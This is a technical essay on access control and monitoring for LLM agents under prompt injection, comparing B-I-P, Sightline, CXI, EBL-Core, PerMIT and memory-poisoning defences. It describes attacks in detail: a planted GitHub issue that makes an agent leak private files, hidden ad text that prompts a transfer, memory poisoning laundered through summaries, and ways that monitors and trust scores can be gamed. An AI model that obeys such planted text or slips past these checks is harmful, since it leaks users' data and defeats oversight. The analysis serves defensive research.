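Hirsch and Clarkson's *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (2013) formally defines "says" in terms of belief. Each person or program has a worldview, the set of statements it believes, and "$A$ says $\varphi$" is true when $\varphi$ is in $A$'s worldview. Hirsch and Clarkson prove that their proof system is sound under this definition, so a valid proof grants only permissions that the rules and the stated beliefs support. But a worldview doesn't record where a belief came from, so once the agent believes a statement from the planted issue, the logic treats it the same as a statement from the owner.

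B-I-P adds the missing record of sources. Shi and colleagues consider task-based and attribute-based control the closest relatives of their intent tuple, and say the new part of their work is that "causal links to beliefs drive authorization". That claim seems too strong, because a list of beliefs doesn't show that the agent acted because of them. A proof in an authorization logic does show that its conclusion follows from its premises.

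### Who fills in the list?

The simplest approach is to have the model report its own reasons. In the version Shi and colleagues describe, the planner must output references to the beliefs it used. This has the same weakness as an `origin` field that the agent fills in, because an attacker can plant text that tells the model what to write.

Models also have trouble with this task when nobody is attacking them. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected model calls from open-source programs that fill slots in a prompt with inputs such as a query or a document. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether the output reflected a given input, and showed it the prompt, the input and the output. It answered yes 98.5–98.9% of the time, although 12–14% of the inputs had no effect. A list made this way would include almost every input in the prompt.

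Stronger models do better. Xu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 for their reference answers, and the three models agreed substantially even before discussing their answers. Each judgment took about 13 seconds and cost four cents, so a call with twenty inputs would cost about 80 cents per judge. Such a judge also has to read the planted text, which could mislead it.

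The host can list the whole context instead of querying a model. This list is complete if the host records everything the model reads. However, this approach causes label creep, because once the model reads one stranger's issue, every later action is low-trust. B-I-P then makes the same trust decisions as a monitor with one label for the whole agent, and the detailed justification serves only as a log.

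### Estimating influence

To list only the inputs behind an action, rather than the whole context, without relying on the model's own account, a system has to measure which inputs influenced the output. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed this in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), keeping only the labels of those inputs. Six of these researchers later worked on FIDES, which takes the safer approach of hiding untrusted text from the planner.

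An input's influence can be measured by removing it and checking whether the output changes, but this fails if the same content appears twice, because the other copy remains. When Xu and colleagues inserted two extra copies of an input, the removal test ranked that input above an irrelevant one only 54–69% of the time, down from 93–97%, where 50% is chance. An attacker could exploit this by planting the same instruction in several issues.

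Another approach is to calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input. But when a model is nearly certain of its answer, small changes have almost no effect, even if the input determined the answer. A planted instruction that the model follows with near certainty could therefore appear to have no influence.

Sightline, Xu and colleagues' own system, uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model brings information from earlier tokens into the computation of later ones. A model has many attention heads, and each one assigns weights to the earlier tokens. If $a_{ti}$ is the weight a head gives to token $i$ when the model is producing output position $t$, the head's reading of an input $S$ is

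$$m_t(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti}$$

Sightline then works as follows:

1. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output, and measures how much each head reads each input.
2. A statistical classifier, trained on calls with known answers, turns these readings into a score. It has to learn which heads matter, because a head can read an input heavily without using it.
3. Sightline keeps an input's label if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$, and drops the label otherwise.

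To set the threshold $\tau$, Xu and colleagues draw one genuine influence from each of $n$ groups of calls. If they want to miss at most a fraction $\alpha$, they use the $k$-th lowest score, with $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. With 999 groups and $\alpha = 1\%$, for example, $\tau$ is the tenth-lowest score. The chance of missing an influence drawn from a new group is then at most 1%, as long as the new group comes from the same distribution as the others.

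This method can offer at best a statistical limit. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input can't affect the output unless some later position attends to that input. But a very low attention weight doesn't rule out influence. They construct an attention head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, although replacing the input would raise the weight to almost one and change the output. They compare this to the branch not taken in Denning's work, where a value affects the result because the branch doesn't run.

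### The agent experiment

To test Sightline on agents, Xu and colleagues replayed tool calls that a Qwen3-8B agent had made under attack on AgentDojo. They analyzed 120 calls from 106 runs, with 517 input-call pairs. They set the target miss rate at 5% and averaged the results over 200 random splits of the data. They calibrated seven other methods of estimating influence in the same way.

| Method | Excess labels removed |
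|---|---|
| Listing the whole context | 0% |
| Sightline | 50.0% |
| AttnTrace, another method based on attention | 38.3% |
| Each of the other six methods | At most 15.7% |

Sightline missed 3.9% of the genuine influences, measured per run. The sample contained 34 calls that carried out an attack, and a policy like that of FIDES, which blocks any consequential call with an untrusted label, blocked all 34.

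This result is encouraging, but not enough to rely on against a determined attacker. Even a true escape rate of 8% would produce no escapes in 34 attack calls about one time in twenty. The limit on misses also depends on new calls resembling the calibration data, and an attacker can write text that doesn't. Xu and colleagues don't report any attacks designed to avoid Sightline's attention measurements.

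They also measured labels rather than completed tasks. The policy blocks a call with one untrusted label as well as one with six, so removing half of the excess labels could unblock far fewer than half of the calls. And when a stranger's text did influence the output, as in a reply to a bug report, a perfect estimate would keep the label and the policy would still block the reply.

Sightline needs access to the model's attention weights, which companies with closed models don't provide. Xu and colleagues get around this by having an open model process the closed model's prompt and output. In their tests, this was about as accurate as using the original model's attention. But the tests only simulated closed models, and all the models were small. It is not yet known whether a small open model can reveal what influenced a much larger one.

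### Fixing the plan first

A host can also make the list complete by controlling what the model reads before it plans, as CaMeL and SPA do. The user's request then justifies the choice of each planned step, so nobody has to query the model or measure its attention. Later values still need their own labels, and planning in advance still can't handle tasks whose steps depend on the data.

| Who fills in the list | GitHub attack | Honest run |
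|---|---|---|
| The model | Leaks if the model leaves out the issue | Works if the model leaves out the bug report |
| The host, with the whole context | Stopped | Refused |
| An estimate of influence | Leaks if the estimate misses the issue | Works if the estimate correctly finds that the bug report had no influence |
| The host, with a plan made from the request alone | Stopped | Works if the agent posts the file unchanged |

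Making the plan first is the only approach in the table that stops the attack and allows the honest run without depending on someone's judgment of what influenced the model. It seems the best choice when the user's request is specific enough to plan from. For other tasks, an estimate could reduce how often the agent has to ask for approval, but I wouldn't use it as the only protection for a payment or a public post.

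### Systems that authorize by intent

Several proposals from 2026 authorize an action by comparing it with a statement of intent. The comparison is only as reliable as the statement, so who wrote the statement matters a great deal.

In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) describe a prototype for managing cloud servers in which the model proposes an action, a target and parameters, and adds its own written justification. A policy engine checks the proposal against the operator's rules, such as a ban on deleting active production databases. A second check compares the justification with live measurements. If the model proposes shutting down a server because of high processor load, but the load is only 15%, the system refuses.

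He and Yu tested this on 10,000 simulated proposals, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The policy rules blocked 2,325 of those, and the comparison with live data blocked the other 175. The checks added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. Those 175 proposals contradicted the live data, but an attacker can supply a true reason. "The open issue asks for details of the other projects" accurately describes what the agent found in the GitHub attack, so it would pass the comparison.

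Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, take the authenticated user's instruction as the reference. Theirs is a position paper that defines what a secure agent should guarantee, and it doesn't include a component to do the checking. It sets out four properties:

- Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from the user, or to content that the user told the agent to follow.
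- Data flow integrity means that sensitive data doesn't reach unauthorized destinations.
- Judgment integrity means that irrelevant text can't sway the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity means that tools do only what their documentation describes.

Instruction integrity correctly separates the GitHub attack from the honest run. But to enforce it, a monitor has to identify what caused each action, which is the same problem as filling in the list.

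Judgment integrity covers a harm that a list of beliefs handles badly. Suppose an agent reviews a scientific paper that includes the sentence "leading experts regard this as the best work in the field". The agent has to read the paper, so the paper belongs in the justification whether or not that sentence affected the review. Qu and colleagues write the agent's decision as $J(q, d)$, where $q$ is the user's request and $d$ is the untrusted data, and they require

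$$J(q,\ d \oplus \delta) = J(q,\ d)$$

for every added text $\delta$ that doesn't change the correct answer. Noninterference would require the same decision for any change to $d$, which would make the review useless. The weaker condition is more sensible, but a monitor can't check it without knowing which changes affect the correct answer. Qu and colleagues find that none of the defences they examined guarantees all four properties. They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing the first two.

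Justifying a tool call does not establish the tool's integrity. For example, an agent can have good reasons to call an image generator that secretly copies the user's passwords. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 add-on skills for agents.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity*, or CXI, does include a checking component. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, places a deterministic gate between the model and its tools. The gate compares each action with trusted records, which include the user's objective, the operator's policy and any approvals. It asks for three kinds of authority:

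- Each protected argument, such as a recipient or a file path, needs authority for its value.
- Content that changes how a system behaves, such as a code patch or a database command, needs authority for its exact effect.
- The call itself needs authority to happen at that time, and for that number of attempts.

A failure log, for instance, may supply the name of the file that needs fixing, but it can't determine which tool is used or mark the change as approved. The gate ties all three authorities to one record of the action, so an approval for one patch doesn't apply to another.

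CXI also treats a choice as untrusted if untrusted content influenced it, even if the agent copied nothing. If a planted issue leads the agent to pick one of two tools from a trusted list, the choice is untrusted even though the tool's name is trusted. To prevent this influence, the host can have the model generate each protected argument separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted material and validated values. This is like making the plan first, but for one argument at a time, and it lets the rest of the agent read untrusted content freely.

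Validated values are the weak point. For example, a validator that accepts any path inside a repository lets a stranger pick any file in it. Santos-Grueiro excludes the quality of the validators from CXI's guarantee.

In 400 test runs on programming tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized arguments, effects or calls. The agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the rest, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the change had no authorization, and 35 because the agent made an authorized change that didn't solve the task.

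EBL-Core, a standard by Wu and colleagues, specifies the last check before an action takes effect. It compares one fully specified action with a trusted intent object, which sets fixed limits and lists the details the agent may fill in. The action must also satisfy two policies, and the second may add requirements to the first but not weaken it. If the action passes every check, the system can issue a single-use grant for that action only. The decision comes with a derivation that a separate program can verify, as in proof-carrying authorization.

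In B-I-P, the agent itself lists the beliefs it used, so the monitor has nothing to compare the list with. In EBL-Core, the policies determine which evidence an action needs. If a payment requires a signed invoice and a current balance, the checker detects when either is missing, expired or contradicted. This ensures that good reasons for the payment exist, but it doesn't show whether something else, such as a planted instruction, prompted it.

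Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for money transfers, and it gave the specified result in all 49 checks. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. These tests show that a program can follow the specification, but they don't show that it would resist an attack on a working agent. Wu and colleagues also don't claim that the intent object correctly represents what the person wanted.

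| Proposal | What it checks | What does the checking | Whose statement of intent it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-I-P | The labels of the beliefs behind an action | The monitor | The agent's |
| Sovereign Agentic Loops | The operator's rules, and whether the stated reason matches live data | A policy engine and a consistency check | The model's |
| Intent-to-execution integrity | Four properties of the whole run | Nothing yet, since it is a definition | The authenticated user's |
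| CXI | Authority for the arguments, the effect and the call | A deterministic gate | The user's objective and the operator's policy and approvals |
| EBL-Core | One final action, two policies and the required evidence | A deterministic checker, whose decision a separate verifier can confirm | A trusted intent object prepared beforehand |

A statement from the agent or the model is easy to get, even for a vague request, but an attacker can influence it. CXI and EBL-Core avoid this problem by using trusted records instead. However, someone has to turn the user's request into those records before the agent acts, and for a vague request, this is as hard as turning it into roles or capabilities.

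## Computing trust from evidence and source

Once the monitor has listed the beliefs behind an action, it must determine whether they are trustworthy enough to act on. Shi and colleagues have proposed two ways to do this. The December 2025 version of B-I-P rates each belief High or Low, while the revision, available by February 2026, computes one number for the whole action. The two methods can give different results for the same call, mostly because the newer one lets a strength in one place offset a weakness in another.

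### High or Low

The first version looks at two things. Evidence strength, $\tau$, is a number for how well supported a belief is. Source assurance, $\pi$, is a category that the monitor derives from the belief's label, and it can be attested, verified or unverified. The trust function is

$$F(\tau, \pi) = \begin{cases} High & \text{if } \tau \ge \theta \text{ and } \pi \in \{attested,\ verified\} \\ Low & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

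Unknown and unsigned sources count as unverified. The threshold $\theta$ is a setting, so suppose it is 0.8. Here are three possible reasons for the agent to publish the configuration file under a public issue:

- The owner logs in and types a request for it. Evidence is 0.95 and the source is verified, so trust is High.
- The owner asks in a voice message, and the speech recognizer is only 70% sure which file the owner named. The source is verified but evidence is 0.7, so trust is Low.
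- A stranger's issue clearly asks for the file. Evidence is 0.95, because nobody could doubt what the issue asks for, but the source is unverified, so trust is Low.

The function requires both conditions, so no amount of evidence makes up for an unverified source. The monitor refuses a high-risk action if even one belief in its justification is Low. If every belief is High, the monitor still prompts a person before allowing the action.

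Shi and colleagues also require $F$ to be monotone. If $\preceq$ ranks unverified below the other two categories, this means

$$\tau \le \tau' \text{ and } \pi \preceq \pi' \ \Rightarrow\ F(\tau, \pi) \le F(\tau', \pi')$$

Weakening the evidence or the source can never raise trust. Without this property, an attacker could gain trust by destroying information. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) measured an example of this using text planted in an agent's long-term memory. One type of defence records what each memory derives from and treats the memory as trusted when the record is inconclusive. When the agent rewrote the planted text in its own words, the link to the source disappeared, and 78% of the attacks succeeded. Treating inconclusive records as untrusted reduced this to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was inconclusive.

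Monotonicity only prevents an attacker from raising trust by removing information. An attacker who can add convincing evidence and raise $\tau$ can still raise trust.

### The safety margin ratio

The revised paper replaces $F$ with a ratio, which it adapts from the factor of safety in engineering:

$$SMR = \frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P}$$

$T_B$ is trust in the belief, $T_I$ is trust in the intent, and $R_P$ is the damage the action could do. The monitor compares the ratio with two thresholds. At or above $\theta_{high}$, the agent acts without asking. Between $\theta_{low}$ and $\theta_{high}$, the monitor asks the user. Below $\theta_{low}$, it denies the action.

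Shi and colleagues show how to score these quantities in two examples. In one, an advertisement on a web page contains an instruction to transfer money to the attacker, written in text that the agent can read but people can't see. Trust in the belief is 0.09, the product of 0.9 for the confidence of the text recognition and 0.1 for the source, an unverified web page. Trust in the intent is 0.3, because a transfer has nothing to do with the user's browsing and the user hasn't confirmed it. The risk of a transfer is 1.0, so the ratio is $0.09 \times 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027$.

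In the other example, an agent operates an app so fast that the user risks an account ban. Trust in the belief is 1.0, trust in the intent is 0.9 and risk is 0.9. Shi and colleagues add a third trust score, 0.2, for the way the agent carries out the task. They multiply the three trust scores and divide by the risk to get a ratio of 0.2.

If trust scores can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed $1/R_P$, which is too low to meet the threshold in either example. In the app example, the risk is 0.9, so the ratio can reach at most 1.11, and the threshold is 1.2. In the transfer example, the risk is 1.0, so the ratio can't exceed 1, and the threshold is 1.5. Shi and colleagues suggest denying actions with a ratio below 1.0. Under that rule, the monitor would deny even a payment the user had personally typed, unless every trust score was exactly 1.

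The transfer example doesn't follow the rule either. The system should deny the transfer at a ratio of 0.027, but it asks the user to confirm it instead. The prompt warns that the command came from a web page and highlights the advertisement, but a user who approves prompts out of habit could still lose the money.

### The same cases under both rules

The table compares the two versions using thresholds of 1.0 and 1.2. It uses a source score of 1.0 for the owner and, following the transfer example, 0.1 for the stranger. The intent score is 0.95 for the owner's two requests and 0.3 for the planted one. Shi and colleagues don't score the risk of publishing a file, so the table includes results for two possible values.

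| Reason for publishing the file | First version | $T_B \times T_I$ | Ratio if risk is 0.5 | Ratio if risk is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's typed request | Asks a person | 0.95 × 1.0 × 0.95 = 0.903 | 1.81, acts | 1.003, asks a person |
| Owner's unclear voice message | Refuses | 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 1.33, acts | 0.74, refuses |
| Stranger's planted issue | Refuses | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.029 | 0.06, refuses | 0.03, refuses |

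With a risk of 0.9, the two versions agree on all three cases. With a risk of 0.5, the agent publishes a file after the unclear voice message without asking anyone, because the good scores for source and intent offset the weak evidence. If the speech recognizer's 70% confidence is accurate, there is a 30% chance that this is the wrong file. The intent score doesn't reflect that chance, since the call matches the transcribed request even if the transcript is wrong.

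The same offset can help an outsider. Suppose a regular customer asks for the file in an unsigned email, and the host scores the source at 0.7 and the evidence and intent at 0.95 each. With a risk of 0.5, the ratio is 1.26, so the agent sends the file. The first version refuses the request because an unsigned source is unverified.

However, multiplying the scores limits how far a high score can offset a low one. No factor exceeds 1, so any single factor below $\theta_{low} \times R_P$ leads to denial. At a risk of 0.5, that threshold is also 0.5. The planted issue's source score of 0.1 limits its ratio to 0.2, however convincing the text is. The revised rule therefore still denies an action when one score is low enough, but the threshold depends on the risk score, so underestimating an action's risk also lowers the trust it needs.

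### Older systems that computed access

Shi and colleagues name risk-adaptive access control as the closest classical relative. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) describes such systems as adjusting permissions to a current estimate of risk, based on signals such as the user's location, device state, time of day and unusual behaviour.

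A well-known early example is *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, by Cheng and colleagues (2007), which softened the military rule on who may read secret documents. It estimated the risk of each access as the value of the information times the probability that the reader would leak it. The system allowed low-risk access, refused high-risk access, and required extra safeguards for anything in between. The safety margin ratio has the same three bands, but it divides trust by risk instead of multiplying probability by value.

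A monitor that divides trust by risk can deny one action and allow another with greater expected harm. Suppose trust $T$ is the probability that an action is what the user wants, and risk $R$ is the harm if it isn't. The expected harm is then $(1 - T) \times R$. A payment with a trust of 0.99 and a risk of 1.0 has an expected harm of 0.01, but the monitor denies it because its ratio, 0.99, is below 1. A minor action with a trust of 0.03 and a risk of 0.02 has nearly twice the expected harm, 0.019, but the monitor allows it because its ratio is 1.5. Engineers can divide a beam's strength by its load because both are forces. Trust and risk have no common unit, so a ratio of 1 has no particular meaning until someone calibrates the two scales against each other.

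*TrustBAC*, by Chakraborty and Ray (2006), gave each user a trust level based on past behaviour, what the system knew about the user, and recommendations from others. This level determined which roles the user could hold. The approach suits a website with many unfamiliar users, but a good record is less informative for an agent, because one that has behaved well for a year could still be misled by a planted issue it reads today. B-I-P improves on this by focusing on individual beliefs. AgentCap's trust score, which falls after each refused call, is closer to TrustBAC.

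### A language model as the judge

Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, extend task-based access control to tasks that no policy covers. When an agent proposes a new task, a language model acts as the judge. It reads the agent's description of its goal, some fixed security principles such as a preference for read-only access, and a list of tools with a risk score for each. It then produces three things:

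- a policy that lists the tools and operations the agent may use
- a composite risk for the task, such as the highest risk score among those tools
- an uncertainty $v$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the judge is very unsure of its policy

The paper suggests several ways to measure $v$: running the judge repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off, asking several different models and measuring how much they disagree, or sampling one model several times and comparing the plans. But in the workflow it describes, the judge just assesses how complex and unfamiliar the request is and states a number.

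The system refers a request to a security officer if either the risk or the uncertainty is above its threshold, and it never refuses a request by itself. A low score on one can't offset a high score on the other, so this rule is more like the first version of B-I-P than the second.

Fleming and colleagues illustrate the design with two invented cases and report no experiment. In the first, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database. The riskiest tool scores 9.5 out of 10, which exceeds the threshold of 8.0, and the uncertainty is 0.75, which exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so an analyst reviews the plan. In the second, a sales agent wants to read the day's new leads and post a count in a Slack channel. The tools score 3.0 and 2.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the task automatically.

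The sales case has the same weakness as the GitHub case. The policy lets the agent read customer records and post to Slack, but it doesn't limit the post to a count. If text planted in a customer record gets the agent to post the records themselves, the policy allows it. Taking the highest individual risk misses this danger, which comes from combining two tools that are fairly safe separately.

Measuring disagreement is also better at detecting confusion than deception, because a text that misleads the judge in the same way every time produces consistent answers and therefore low uncertainty. Fleming and colleagues leave both calibration and resistance to prompt injection to future work.

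### Raising a score with plausible text

Some scores are harder for an attacker to change than others. In the transfer example, the source score depends on which part of the screen the text came from. The operating system tracks this, and nothing written on the page can change it. The evidence score comes from the text recognizer, and an attacker can raise it by using clearer type. It measures whether the agent read the text correctly, which has little to do with whether the text is true or whether anyone should act on it.

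A score is calibrated if it matches how often beliefs with that score are correct, so about 90% of beliefs scored 0.9 should be correct. Shi and colleagues list calibration as an open problem, along with stopping attackers from faking low uncertainty. These are separate problems because a score can be well calibrated on ordinary text and still be too high on text that an attacker wrote to raise it.

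Louck's experiments suggest that this is a serious problem. A language model scored stored memories for maliciousness from 0 to 100, and the system blocked those at or above a threshold. The attacks had each passed through a step that hid their origin, such as the agent's own summary. The test covered three models, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate tasks.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate tasks allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
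|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

No threshold both stops the attacks and keeps the agent useful, because many malicious and legitimate memories look equally harmless. A better judge would probably improve these figures, but results varied a lot between models. In a larger test on eight models, the judge based on GPT-5-chat flagged nothing, so attacks succeeded as often as with no defence.

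Attackers can also fake agreement by planting the same claim in several places. Louck tested a rule that trusted a value if any memory supporting it looked harmless, or if at least two memories agreed on it. The rule stopped every direct attack, but when the attacker used summaries, echoes from trusted tools or planted agreement, 68% of attacks succeeded, the same as with no defence. The rule is easy to beat because the attacker needs only one harmless-looking memory. A rule that judged a value by its most suspicious-looking supporting memory would be harder to beat.

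### Averages and minimums

The same choice comes up whenever an action rests on several beliefs. Shi and colleagues' examples each score a single source, but a working agent may have read dozens. Suppose it has read nine texts with a source score of 1.0 and one planted issue with a score of 0.1. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times 1.0 + 0.1}{10} = 0.91$$

With evidence and intent at 0.95 and risk at 0.5, this gives a ratio of 1.64, so the agent acts. The attacker can raise the average further by adding an instruction to the planted issue telling the agent to read the project's documentation first. Each trusted page slightly reduces the bad source's weight in the average without reducing its influence on the agent.

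The minimum is 0.1 however many good texts the agent reads. In general,

$$\min(x_1, \dots, x_n, y) \le \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

for any new score $y$, so adding text can't raise trust. Multiplying all the scores also has this property, but it penalizes long tasks. Twenty sources that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.36.

Taking the minimum trust score is the numerical version of the low-water-mark rule, and it causes the same label creep. Averaging avoids label creep only by ignoring the possibility that the bad source determined the action.

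### Requiring independent sources

There is still a good case for graded trust. A system with only two labels can't distinguish a misheard word from a forged request, or posting a thank-you note from sending a payment. Grades also let a system ask users only about doubtful cases, so they are less likely to approve everything without reading. An agent that can never raise its trust in outside information can't do much with it. When Louck removed his own system's only way to raise trust, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

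The disagreement is about what should be able to raise trust. In Louck's system, a more convincing text never does. The monitor records each memory's origin when the agent saves it, based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted text remains untrusted, including the agent's own summaries. If an untrusted memory supplies an important value, such as the recipient of a payment, the agent may act on it only in one of two situations:

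- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, such as the company's supplier registry and the bank.
- The user approves that exact action, with an approval that works once.

Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organizations or administrative domains, and don't rely on the same upstream data. Louck tested this requirement by letting the attacker take over trusted sources. Attacks using one compromised source never succeeded. Attacks using two compromised sources from the same domain succeeded 67% of the time against a monitor that only counted sources, but never against one that checked domains. Attacks using two independent compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time against either monitor, and requiring three confirmations stopped them.

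Louck's system can still be stricter about riskier actions. He recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments or changes to permissions, and the user's approval for the most serious actions. The monitor can count the confirmations, and an attacker has to compromise another organization to get each additional one.

In the main comparison, no attack succeeded on any of eight models. The system allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmations. When a legitimate action relied on an untrusted source and lacked those confirmations, the system always left it for the user to approve. These results follow largely from the design, because the monitor blocks exactly the kind of action that counts as a successful attack, as long as its origin labels are correct. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources are available in practice.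 A supplier's account number may well have them, but a stranger's bug report usually won't, and no registry can confirm that the owner wants to publish a salary, so the last two cases go back to the user.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets ordinary users supply the confirmations. When a user approves stored content for use with a particular tool, the system logs an endorsement of that exact content. Each identity can endorse an item once. After $N$ endorsements, the item becomes "community-confirmed" and later users can use it without rechecking it. If someone rejects an item, promotion stops and a panel of later users decides.

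If each honest reviewer catches a poisoned item with probability at least $q$, and the attacker controls $f$ identities, then the chance of promotion without a rejection is at most

$$(1 - q)^{N - f}$$

With $q = 0.6$, $N = 10$ and $f = 2$, this is $0.4^8$, or about 0.07%. The panel adds a second route, bringing the total to about 0.9% per attempt. Requiring more endorsements doesn't reduce the panel's contribution, so beyond a certain point only better reviewers lower the total.

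The calculation assumes that a reviewer's chance of catching the poison stays at least $q$ even after others have missed it. If all eight honest reviewers used the same model and always made the same decision, the chance that they all approved would be 40% instead of 0.07%. Jiang and colleagues find in simulations that correlated errors raise the risk, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. In their live experiment, communities of up to 90 agents built shared knowledge for a customer-service benchmark, but each community used one model family for all its exploring and reviewing. None of the 12 planted injections became community-confirmed, though with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as about 22%. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested attackers who adapt their text to fool live reviewers.

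For a single user, a person or a language model approves or rejects each request. With a language model reviewing requests, no attacks succeeded on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email takes effect in a later session. But only 0–10% of attacks succeeded even when every request was approved, so this result is weak evidence that the reviewers judge requests well. On the four main models, the language-model reviewers also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests.

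The two systems differ in how far an approval extends. In Louck's system, a user's approval covers one action with its exact value and amount. In PerMIT, an approval covers an exact value for a given tool, and the agent can reuse that approval for other tasks. For example, an email address the user approved for one message remains approved as a recipient for later ones. The user answers fewer questions, but each approval then depends on the user having foreseen its later uses.

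Jiang and colleagues define trust by origin and authorization, "not factual correctness." B-I-P's evidence score is partly an attempt to measure correctness. Used as an extra reason to refuse or ask, the score can catch errors that source labels miss, such as misread text, outdated facts and a model's own mistakes. But letting a high score compensate for a bad source is risky, because an attacker who controls the text can often control the score.

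## The combined rule and what its theorem proves

The December 2025 version of B-I-P combines labels, justifications and trust values into a single decision. It also needs a risk function $\rho$ that rates each action High or Low. Shi and colleagues give outbound posts, writes to external networks and destructive file operations as examples of high risk. For a planned action $\alpha$, their rules amount to this procedure:

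1. If the agent has no permission for $\alpha$, deny it.
2. If $\rho(\alpha)$ is Low, allow it.
3. If the justification is missing or the monitor can't verify it, deny $\alpha$.
4. If any belief in the justification has Low trust, deny $\alpha$.
5. Otherwise, ask a person.

A classical monitor only checks permissions. B-I-P adds nothing to that check for low-risk actions, which run regardless of what the agent has read. A simpler policy for high-risk actions would be to ask a person to approve each one. B-I-P still requires that approval but refuses some requests before they reach the person. As a result, the person gets fewer prompts and fewer chances to approve an attack, but the owner can't approve a harmless reply if its justification includes a stranger's bug report.

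### The GitHub incident, event by event

Shi and colleagues model a run as a sequence of events. `recv` is the arrival of some text, `plan` is the agent's choice of an action and its justification, `permit` is the monitor's permission, and `exec` is the action itself. They trace the GitHub leak through these events with and without B-I-P:

| Event | What happens | Permissions only | B-I-P |
|---|---|---|---|
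| `recv` | The planted issue arrives. The host labels it as unverified output from the issue tool, so its trust is Low. | Continues | Continues |
| `plan` | The agent plans to post a private file under the public issue, and cites the planted issue. | Continues | Continues |
| `permit` | The monitor checks the post, which is high-risk. | Allows it | Denies it |
| `exec` | The agent posts the file. | The file leaks | Doesn't happen |

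This is a reconstruction on paper, not an experiment. Shi and colleagues assigned the label, the risk rating and the justification themselves, and the denial follows from those choices. In particular, they assume that an agent under an attacker's influence will cite the attacker's text as a reason.

Their trace also merges two calls, because the body of the comment is a call to `read_file`. In the real attack, the agent read the private files before it published anything. A separate `read_file` call doesn't resemble any of their high-risk examples, so the monitor would probably allow it even though a stranger's text prompted it.

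The rules deny the post outright, but the trace lists the outcome as either denial or human review. If a person can approve the post, the leak is still possible, even though the trace marks it as unreachable.

### A short proof

Shi and colleagues then state a safety theorem, which they call non-interference. Let $C$ be the set of beliefs cited in the last plan before the agent executes $\alpha$. In every run that contains $exec(\alpha)$,

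$$\rho(\alpha) = High \ \Rightarrow\ Trust(\varphi, \lambda) = High \ \text{ for every } (\varphi, \lambda) \in C$$

Their proof sketch combines three claims:

- The host labels every input and the agent justifies every plan, so $C$ contains at least every belief the agent used.
- If any belief in $C$ has Low trust, the monitor denies the action, so the run contains no `permit` event for it and no `exec` event either.
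- The trust function is monotone, so nobody can raise trust by weakening the evidence or the source, and the monitor treats omitted beliefs as Low.

The formula follows from the monitor's denials alone, as long as every action has to pass through the monitor. It nearly restates the rule, since the monitor denies high-risk actions that cite low-trust beliefs, and so no run contains such an action. The formula refers only to the values the trust function returns, so it would hold even if that function weren't monotone, although monotonicity affects whether those values are any good.

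The owner needs a guarantee about the set $U$ of beliefs the agent actually used. The formula provides one only if $U \subseteq C$, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the claim that justifications are complete. Shi and colleagues' formal obligation doesn't ensure completeness, because it requires only that the justification not be empty.

Treating omissions as Low helps only when the monitor can detect them, as with an empty list. If the agent in the GitHub attack leaves the planted issue out of an otherwise genuine list, the monitor requests a person's approval instead of denying the action. The theorem still holds because $C$ contains no low-trust belief, but the request shows only trusted reasons, and the person reviewing it is the only protection left.

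### A note that comes back trusted

The theorem can also fail to protect the owner even when the justification is complete, because it covers only the last plan before the action. Suppose the planted issue leads the agent to save the note "Publish the project summary under issue 12" in a local file. The plan to save the note cites the issue, but saving a note is low-risk, so the monitor allows it. In a later session, the agent reads the note. If the host labels local files as the owner's, the note has High trust. The agent can then cite everything it used for the post, and the monitor will again ask a person instead of denying the action.

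Biba's strict integrity and low-water-mark policies prevent this because an agent that has read the issue can leave only an untrusted note. B-I-P has no such rule for low-risk writes. The path field in its belief label could record that the note came from the issue, but only if the host carries that history through the file. A monotone trust function doesn't help because it receives the wrong label.

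Shi and colleagues refer to assumptions A1 to A4 but don't list them. A1 apparently makes justifications mandatory, since their example of weakening it is to make them optional. For the theorem to protect the owner, at least these conditions have to hold:

- Every action passes through the monitor.
- The host labels inputs correctly, and the labels survive storage and rewriting.
- Each justification includes every belief the agent used.
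- The risk function rates every harmful action High.

The last condition is easy to overlook. An agent that fetches a web page can put the owner's salary in the page's address, which sends the salary to whoever runs the site. If the host treats fetching as a harmless read, the monitor allows the call without checking its justification.

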